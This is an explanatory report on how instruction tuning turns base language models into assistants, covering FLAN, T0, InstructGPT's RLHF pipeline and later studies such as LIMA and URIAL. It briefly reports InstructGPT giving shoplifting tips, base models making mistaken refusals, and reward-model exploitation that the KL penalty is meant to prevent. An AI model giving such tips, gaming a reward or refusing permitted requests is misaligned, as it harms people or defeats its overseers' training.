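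A special token separated each input from its answer, which gave FLAN a boundary that web pages don't have. The tuning ran for only 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, while LaMDA-PT's pretraining data contained 2.49 trillion.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) collected prompts for a third model, T0, through an open call, as described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Thirty-six people from eight countries contributed. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand the prompt, and the organizers encouraged unusual ones. In one, an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. The collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and T0 was trained on part of it. T0 has 11 billion parameters and is based on Google's T5,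 which has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. T0's training scored only its answers, so it never had to predict a command.

### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

A model trained on thousands of translations can translate the next sentence without relying much on the instruction. All three groups therefore tested their models on tasks left out of the extra training. Mishra and colleagues set aside 12 of their 61 tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters and trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so the version of FLAN tested on translation was tuned without translation data. Webson and colleagues trained one main model and left out four kinds of task, including natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

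FLAN's results are the most useful here because Wei and colleagues also tested its base model, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Trivia questions (% correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
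| Writing a sentence from given words (ROUGE-1) | 3.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 |

On most of these tests, FLAN did about as well without examples as its base model did with them, so the tuning had largely replaced the examples. Romanian is an exception, perhaps because FLAN's training was mostly in English.

The base model's low scores without examples were measured with prompts in GPT-3's style, which included labels and other cues. Wei and colleagues also tried giving it FLAN's instructions, but it scored near zero on most tasks that required writing. Given the sentence "The dog runs" and a command to translate it into French, the base model wrote "The dog runs after the cat", continuing the sentence instead of translating it. FLAN's results show how much a model can gain when further training stops it from continuing the text this way.

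Tuning helped much less on tasks that already consisted of continuing text. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which ask for the end of an unfinished sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues suggest that instructions are largely redundant for such tasks. T0 had a similar problem with HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage. Its median score was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% after Webson and colleagues removed them. These results fit the idea that the training helps mainly where carrying out a command differs from continuing it.

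T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters, and it beat its own base model on all 11. But these were multiple-choice tests, scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers. A model that would have responded to the question with another question can still get full marks if it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. T0's scores are therefore good evidence that it chose better answers, but they don't show how often it would have written an answer.

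Webson and colleagues also tested how much the wording of a prompt affected GPT-3. On one test of natural language inference, GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the wording from the GPT-3 paper and a median of about 53% with nine other wordings. Guessing would score 50%. Training T0 on more prompts per dataset raised its median scores on most tests and usually made its results depend less on the wording.

### Whether the instructions mattered

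The gains might have come from practice at tasks rather than from the instructions. Wei and colleagues tested this by training two versions of FLAN without instructions. One saw only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." The other also saw the name of the task and dataset before each input. They then gave both versions ordinary instructions for four kinds of unfamiliar task.

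| Training prompts | Average score | Translation only |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 55.2 | 30.7 |
| Task and dataset names | 46.6 | 25.9 |
| Inputs and outputs alone | 37.3 | 15.0 |

The version trained on inputs and outputs alone had been trained to produce an answer of some kind. It still fell far behind, presumably because nothing in its training connected the wording of a command with the task to perform.

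Mishra and colleagues found the same thing in another way. When they added more training tasks, their model with instructions got better at unfamiliar tasks, while the model without instructions showed no sign of improving.

### FLAN and the size of the model

Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. It substantially improved results on unfamiliar tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened them for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

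Other results make it unlikely that this is a general rule. T0 improved on its base model at both 11 billion and 3 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues also saw gains with BART, which had only 140 million, though they compared it with a model trained without instructions rather than one with no further training. Webson and colleagues gave two possible reasons why their results differed from FLAN's. T5 had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, which they consider a more effective form of pretraining, and their prompts were more varied. They tested neither explanation. FLAN's recipe probably needed a large model, but other recipes worked on smaller ones.

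Making models larger didn't fix every failure either. FLAN failed to return the second word of a sentence, a task much like the one GPT-2 had failed in the Turking Test. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

### How OpenAI got its first commands

OpenAI wanted a model that could do whatever its customers asked, which seldom resembled the tasks in standard language tests. But customers rarely sent bare commands to GPT-3, so OpenAI had few real examples of them to train on.

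OpenAI solved this problem by asking contractors to write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, which had to be varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples. The rest were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to GPT-3. OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it in early 2021. Customers then sent instructions to that model through a web page with a warning that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. These prompts became the main source for the later stages.

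A team of about 40 contractors wrote and judged the responses. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI chose them partly for how well they recognized sensitive content.

### Demonstrations

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Contractors wrote a response, called a demonstration, to each prompt. The training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 written by contractors and 1,430 by customers. The set had fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because OpenAI turned one instruction with several worked examples into several prompts, each with a different example as the case to solve.

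Most demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for those written in response to the contractors' own prompts. Given the command to make a shopping list from the zucchini recipe, which GPT-3 had continued with baking instructions, the contractor just listed nine ingredients.

The researchers trained GPT-3 on the specially written demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which would normally be a reason to stop. They continued because further passes improved how people rated its responses. The version that best predicted unseen demonstrations was therefore not the one people preferred.

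### Rankings and the reward model

In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36, so the training set had far more comparisons than its 33,207 prompts.

The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model with 6 billion parameters that gives each response a single number. They minimized

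$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other response in the pair, $K$ is the number of ranked responses, $D$ is the set of comparisons and $r_\theta$ is the reward. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that people prefer the first response. If the preferred response has a reward 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If its reward is 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13.

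This formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the result. The researchers shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of the contractors whose data it was trained on, and 69.6% of those of other contractors. Both figures are close to the limit, since two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

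### Reinforcement learning

The final stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that score well with the reward model. It used 31,144 customer prompts and no further human judgments. The model received a prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This happened 256,000 times, or about eight times per prompt. The full objective is to maximize

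$$E_{(x,y)}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

where $\pi^{RL}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the model at the start of this stage, which had already learned from demonstrations. The average in the first part is over customer prompts and the model's own responses to them.

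The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. This is needed because the reward model makes mistakes, and a model that optimizes too hard against it will find responses that score well because of those mistakes. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so the penalty is only 0.09 for a response that has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start.

The $\gamma$ term is the ordinary pretraining objective, applied to text from GPT-3's pretraining data. InstructGPT therefore kept learning to continue documents while it learned to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

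### The moon-landing command at each stage

The table shows what each stage changes in the moon-landing example from the start of this report. All the numbers, here and in the table, are invented. The base model continued the command with more commands 36% of the time and with an explanation about 18% of the time. The table splits the explanations into those a 6-year-old could follow and those that are too difficult.

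| Continuation | Base model | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More commands | 36% | 1% | under 1% |
| Explanation a child can follow | 8% | 55% | 90% |
| Explanation that is too difficult | 10% | 40% | 9% |
| Anything else | 46% | 4% | under 1% |

For the demonstration, a contractor might write, "Three astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket. Two of them walked on it, and then they all came home." Training raises the probability of these words after the command. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model usually produces a response after any command, and almost never a list of more commands. But it is still imitating, and its explanations vary as much as the text it predicts a contractor might write.

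Next, a contractor ranks four of the model's responses, putting a simple explanation first, one about lunar orbits second, a paragraph on why the Moon shines third, and a command to explain gravity last. From this and many other rankings, the reward model learns to give simple explanations higher scores. The ranking doesn't change the model that writes the responses.

Reinforcement learning uses those scores to shift the probabilities. If training maximized the first part of the objective exactly, the result would be

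$$\pi^{RL}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same kind of multiplication as in the "Answer:" example. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a reward lead of just 0.1 would multiply a response's odds by about 148. Real training probably stopped well short of this limit, but the formula shows that a reward can raise a response's odds as a cue does, without any change to the prompt.

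### How InstructGPT compared with other models

Contractors compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they preferred the largest InstructGPT. Every model in the table has 175 billion parameters.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 71% |
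| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN's data | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 79% |

Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the full-sized GPT-3, so for these customers' tasks, further training helped more than making the model a hundred times larger.

### The prefix competition

The researchers put a block of text, called the few-shot prefix, in front of every prompt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. To choose it, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida held a competition. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes. The reward model scored GPT-3's responses with each prefix, and one of Almeida's won.

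That prefix raised GPT-3's share of wins against InstructGPT from 15% to 29%. The reward model's formula, which relates preference rates to differences in quality, gives one way to judge the size of this improvement. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%, which corresponds to a drop in the quality difference from 1.73 to 0.90. By this measure, two people working for an hour each closed about half the gap without changing any of GPT-3's parameters.

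This probably understates what prompting could achieve. Lowe and Almeida tried only four prefixes in the final contest and used the winner for stories, summaries and questions alike, whereas a skilled user could have written a new prompt for each. But an ordinary user of InstructGPT doesn't need to write such prompts. The remaining gap also can't all come from GPT-3 treating commands as text to continue, because InstructGPT won about as often against the model trained on demonstrations, which had already learned to respond. Much of its advantage over that model must come from the quality of its responses.

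### Whether the test was fair

The test prompts came from users of early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI ran a second test on prompts written for GPT-3, leaving out the few-shot prefix because these prompts already suited GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

The second test removes most of the disadvantage of a bare command, because the natural continuation of its prompts was already the answer. InstructGPT's lead did not shrink much on these prompts, which suggests that the training improved the answers themselves as well as the model's ability to recognize commands. For example, on tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

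The judges could also have been biased, since they had produced the training data. OpenAI hired a second group of contractors who had produced none of it, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. But both groups had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0. On OpenAI's prompts, the resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, and worse than GPT-3 trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. This is probably because the tasks differed. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for ideas or for open-ended writing such as stories. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which are common in academic datasets because software can score them. Learning to answer "yes" or "positive" teaches a model to comply, but prepares it poorly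 for writing a story.

### Compliance without judgment

InstructGPT sometimes carried out kinds of commands that were rare in its training. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it answered the French command about the frog with a story in French. Given the same command in Swedish, it wrote the story mostly in English and called the frog "the groda", after the Swedish word. GPT-3 had kept to Swedish but hadn't written a story, which shows that handling a language and responding to a command are separate abilities.

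InstructGPT also complied when it shouldn't have. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 listed more questions, while InstructGPT suggested hiding food in clothes, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed this order only for the final evaluations.

### The cost of the training

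The researchers measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to one day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

These figures leave out the contractors' work. The researchers write only that collecting the data and training the models, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

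After reinforcement learning, the model also did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, a drop the researchers call an alignment tax. They raised the penalty $\beta$ on a small model to as much as 100 times its usual value, but this didn't repair the losses and greatly lowered the reward. Mixing in pretraining text, which the $\gamma$ term does, worked better. The table gives scores for models with 175 billion parameters, with worked examples in the prompt. The scores for SQuADv2 and DROP, two reading comprehension tests, measure word overlap with a correct answer.

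| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding pretraining text recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation. It also raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, which makes sense because HellaSwag tests how well a model continues a passage.

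Without worked examples, the losses on reading comprehension were larger. InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, where GPT-3 scored 27.5. One possible reason is that a correct answer in DROP can be as short as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points for every extra word. Worked examples show how short the answer should be, and with them the gap was only 2 points. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, part of the alignment tax was a change in how the model answered rather than a loss of ability. The explanation doesn't account for translation, where InstructGPT was still 3 points behind with examples.

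### Unfinished text as a request

The contractors who helped train InstructGPT had to work out what the customer wanted from each prompt, and sometimes the customer wanted more text rather than a command carried out. The instructions for the final evaluations include a prompt that begins "There once was a wise frog named Julius", for which contractors could assume the task was to continue the story. During training, contractors skipped prompts if the task was very unclear.

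Prompts that called for a continuation were fairly common. Contractors marked 17.9% of the training prompts with demonstrations as continuation-style, and 15.5% of those with rankings. One of OpenAI's made-up examples introduces an article about cover letters and breaks off after "It's important to spend some time". A model that had learned only to answer would do badly here, perhaps by asking how it could help with the cover letter instead of continuing the article.

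The training thus still treated continuing the text as something a user might want. The right response to a command therefore depends on the text around it, as it did for GPT-3. If a teacher types "Ideas for my science class", then "1. Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old", then "2.", the most helpful response is another command.

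## What instruction tuning changes, 2023 to 2026

InstructGPT carried out commands that GPT-3 had only continued, and OpenAI thought the training had mostly unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had. But InstructGPT could have behaved the same way if the training had taught it how to carry out commands. From 2023, researchers tried to tell these explanations apart by removing parts of the tuning, such as most of the examples or the instructions themselves, and checking whether the model still complied.

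### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from web pages where a response follows a request: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. The researchers wrote 200 more and took the other 50 from an expanded version of Natural Instructions. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, so that the rest would read like an assistant's.

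Crowd workers compared responses from LIMA and other models to 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, 58% of those with Google's Bard and 43% of those with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

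Some of LIMA's best evidence comes from conversations. Its 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in ten test conversations 15 of the model's 42 responses failed. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data, 1 of 46 failed. The added examples can make conversation the expected format, though 30 are hardly enough to teach a model to converse.

But Zhou and colleagues didn't test the same base model with a good prompt as a control, so they couldn't measure what the 1,000 examples had changed. Another objection, raised in the forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, is that they ran no benchmark tests. The careful selection doesn't seem to have been essential either. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. The resulting models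 consistently beat those trained on more carefully chosen examples, with GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as judges.

### Where base and tuned models differ

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its tuned version one token at a time. The tuned model answered 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and everything the tuned model had written so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

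Many of the tokens that the base model ranked low were stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The factual content was mostly the same. In an answer about dogs, the base model's top-ranked tokens included the key word "Chihuahua" and details of the breed's size.

The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on, as we would expect if base models continue documents. Text that follows a question may or may not answer it, but after "Thank you for asking! The" an answer is already under way. The 77.7% figure therefore measures how well a base model continues an answer that another model has started, which is weak evidence about whether it would have started one.

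### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues also tried to get answers without tuning. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample questions with friendly, well-organized answers. One question is how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer explains why that is wrong and offers constructive advice.

OpenAI's models scored the responses to 1,000 prompts on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety, using a scale of 1 to 5. The "template only" column shows the scores for a prompt that marks where the instruction ends and the response begins but includes no examples.

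| Base model | Template only | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

URIAL raised Llama 2 70B's helpfulness score from 3.70 to 4.72 and its safety score from 1.50 to 4.96. The larger gain was in handling harmful requests, which depends more on judgment than on recognizing a command.

These near-ties disappeared with newer models and a harder test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, which scores answers to an opening question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. With URIAL, GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on opening questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the tuned GPT-4. Part of the gap arises because URIAL contains no follow-up questions. Adding some raised Llama 3.1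 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

Sampling settings mattered too. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, the base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on opening questions with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the tuned model's scores hardly changed. Some apparent failures to follow instructions may therefore result from unlucky sampling.

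Zhao and colleagues then removed either the questions or the answers from URIAL's three examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 with no examples, 4.48 with only the questions, 6.83 with only the answers and 6.95 with both. Three questions in a row look like a list of questions, so the model was less likely to answer than with no examples. The answers show what sort of text comes next, even without their questions.

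### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly removed part of the training data by replacing every instruction in LIMA's examples, including the added conversations, with an empty string. They then trained base models on the responses. Ordinary instruction tuning raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response $y$ after its instruction $x$. This training directly raised only $p(y)$, because the data no longer paired responses with instructions.

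Hewitt and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. Many developers of newer base models intentionally include instruction data in pretraining, but OLMo's developers did not. The evaluation used AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two responses, with a correction for the advantage of longer responses. Each tested model was compared with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA's data, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

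Llama 2 won 2.4% of comparisons before fine-tuning and 43.3% after fine-tuning on responses alone, without the instructions. OLMo's win rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%. Including the instructions would have helped only a little more.

Tests ruled out two simple explanations. All the prompts, including the base models', had tags naming the user and the assistant, and those words might have cued the models to respond. With the tags changed to "A" and "B", response-trained Llama 2 still had a win rate of 41.8%. The responses might also have revealed the instructions by restating them. After GPT-4 found and rewrote 99 responses that began this way, OLMo still had a win rate of 43.3%.

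Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models already match instructions with responses but give all good responses too little probability. To test the matching, they measured how often a model gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The untuned Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%, so tuning had not improved the matching.

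This could work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a tiramisu recipe, 0.00001 to an answer to some other question, and almost all the rest to other continuations, such as a request for a cake recipe. Suppose training on responses then makes every answer 10,000 times as likely relative to those other continuations. After dividing by the new total, the tiramisu recipe has a probability of about 90% and the wrong answer about 1%. The training made answers in general more likely, and the tiramisu recipe is the most likely answer because the base model already ranked it above the wrong one.

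### Poems, Python and chess

Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on five narrow datasets, each with 374 to 1,000 examples of a single task. This time they kept the inputs, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title. If a model only has to learn what good responses look like, this training should fail because it uses the wrong kind of response. The table gives win rates against the same instruction-tuned opponents.

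| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School math problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poems, but its results table lists that figure for math.) A response can follow an instruction and still lose to a better one, so these figures don't measure compliance.

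When Hewitt and colleagues asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems wrote ordinary prose about geography and early settlers. The model trained on math usually kept one feature of its training format, ending with the four hash marks and number that mark a final answer in that dataset. It used the full math format mainly for requests that resembled math problems.

The models trained on chess were the exception, writing chess games in response to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games nearly always open with one of a few moves, so those moves become overwhelmingly probable. The inputs may also matter, since the chess data gave only the two players' ratings, while the other datasets had requests or questions in words.

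These results support the view that tuning makes an existing ability the default. Training on a few hundred poems can make a model less likely to continue a request with another request, but it can't teach the model to explain place names.

### Three rules written by hand

How complicated is the change that makes a base model comply? The 77.7% agreement that Lin and colleagues found doesn't settle this. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and knowing which other moves to change could still be very hard. So they wrote the changes by hand, as three rules that add to or subtract from a token's score:

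1. Raise the score of the end-of-text token by 15/250 for every token of the response so far.
2. Change the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Angle brackets and the vertical bar, which base models copied from the tags, lose 4 points. "I" loses 5, "We" and "What" lose 3, and "should" loses 6. Seven others, including list markers, the line break and the exclamation mark, gain 1.
3. Subtract 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared in the response.

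"I", "We" and "should" are on the list because the base models used them to begin mistaken refusals. For "What", the paper's code has a penalty of 5 instead of 3. The code also applies the third rule to the words of the instruction, which makes the model less likely to repeat the question.

The rules form a second, very crude language model, $p_{\text{rules}}$, which gives each token $w$ a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. At every step, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities:

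$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, so that the results add up to 1. A token needs a reasonable probability from both models to do well.

Here is an invented example for the first token after the moon-landing command. It uses only the second rule and a vocabulary of four tokens.

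| Token | Base model | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle bracket | 0.45 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.0082 | 0.07 |
| What | 0.25 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.0124 | 0.10 |
| I | 0.20 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.0013 | 0.01 |
| The | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.82 |

The rules only lower the scores of three continuations that don't answer the request. This moves "The" from the least likely token to by far the most likely, even though its own score doesn't change. The base model then has to supply everything that follows "The", including the facts about the moon.

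With these rules Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on math. It won only 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the penalty on repeated words, and 16.3% without the fixed changes. After 100 tokens the ending rule multiplies the odds of stopping by about 400, which keeps the model from rambling on after it answers. The base model's 2.4% must therefore partly reflect answers that it failed to end.

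Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by trial and error on a separate set of 56 instructions, so the rules reflect some knowledge of how base models fail. The answers are also mediocre. Of the three printed in the paper, only an explanation of kickball is really good. But no rule mentions recipes, history or any other task, which is strong evidence that much of the change from continuing a command to carrying it out is simple.

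### Formats and meanings

A model can produce the right kind of output without using the instruction's content. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, argued that this accounts for much of the measured benefit of instruction tuning. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the expanded Natural Instructions dataset and tested it on 119 tasks not used in training.

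On classification tasks, the untuned model gave one of the allowed labels only 27% of the time. After training on a single example from each task, it did so 97% of the time, and its accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking an allowed label at random scored 42.6%, so nearly all of that gain could have come from learning to answer with a label. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model had by then learned more than the format.

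Kung and Peng also stripped the task definitions, leaving only the list of labels for classification tasks and nothing for tasks that required writing. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as those with full definitions. In Wei and colleagues' FLAN experiments, however, training without instructions greatly lowered the scores. The results probably differ because Kung and Peng's prompts kept two worked examples, which can convey the task by themselves, while the FLAN prompts had none.

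Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 varied instructions closer to what users ask of a chatbot, behaved differently. When Kung and Peng removed the task definitions at test time, its score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it was evidently using them. Learning the output format may be enough to do well on a benchmark of labels, but it isn't enough to write the particular piece a user requests.

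### How superficial is tuning?

LIMA's results suggested that extra examples add little. In one test with 7-billion-parameter models, up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data brought no improvement in helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT. However, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that performance on tasks that standard benchmarks can score, such as problem-solving and coding, kept rising with up to 10,000 examples, roughly following a power law. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn an assistant's manner from relatively few examples and keep improving at mathematics with many more.

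*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by separating the simple part of tuning from the rest. The simple part was large, but the remainder involved reasoning and the use of context.

Much of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of a computer program:

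$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with parameters $\theta$. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a few changed parameters, so LIMA and URIAL can be compared on the same scale. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

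Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small image, could be enough for strong results on some of their tasks, which covered math, translation and instruction following. But the best results from a base model usually took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

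That supports the idea that tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach. But a gigabyte is a lot of information to call superficial, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately leave open where the definition's limit lies.

### Inside matched models

If tuning only makes an ability easier to use, some trace of that ability should already exist inside the base model. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, looked for one in seven base models and their tuned versions, using the habit of explaining things by analogy. Xu recorded the models' internal activations for prompts such as "Explain bar codes using an analogy" and "Explain bar codes technically". The average difference between the two kinds gives a direction $v$. Adding it to a layer's activations $x$ while the model writes,

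$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

should produce more analogies, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Researchers call this steering.

Xu extracted such a direction from every base model, but steering with it worked much better in some models than in others. Another language model scored the steered outputs from 1 to 5 on their analogies, fluency and relevance to the question, and Xu combined the three scores with a harmonic mean.

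| Model family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (three sizes) | 1.36 to 1.88 | 3.52 to 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 (three sizes) | 2.57 to 3.05 | 3.14 to 3.23 |

Xu attributes the pattern to how much instruction data each model was trained on. Qwen 2.5's developers included such data in pretraining, and Gemma 2's did not. The directions in the base and tuned models were also nearly identical in Qwen, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma.

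The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a low total can't show whether the direction had no effect or the model was simply continuing the prompt, a problem that Xu acknowledges. Gemma's base models got only about 1.2 for relevance because they don't answer questions, so even perfect analogies in perfect prose would have given a harmonic mean of just 2.4. Xu also measured how far steering shifted the next-token probabilities, which doesn't depend on a judge. The shift was much smaller in Gemma's base models than in its tuned ones, but it was smallest of all in the largest tuned Qwen model, where Xu takes it to mean that the direction was already in use. A small shift can't easily be evidence that the direction has little effect in one model and that it is already in use in another.

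Another difficulty is that Xu lists Llama 3.1's pretraining as pure next-token prediction, like Gemma's, yet its base model falls between the other two families. Because the three families differ in many ways, the role of instruction data is a reasonable guess that needs a controlled test.

### Rewards from a checking program

Developers can also train a base model to comply without showing it any good responses. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used requests with conditions that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, the program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training can only reward responses the model writes, so the model must meet some of the conditions by chance at first.

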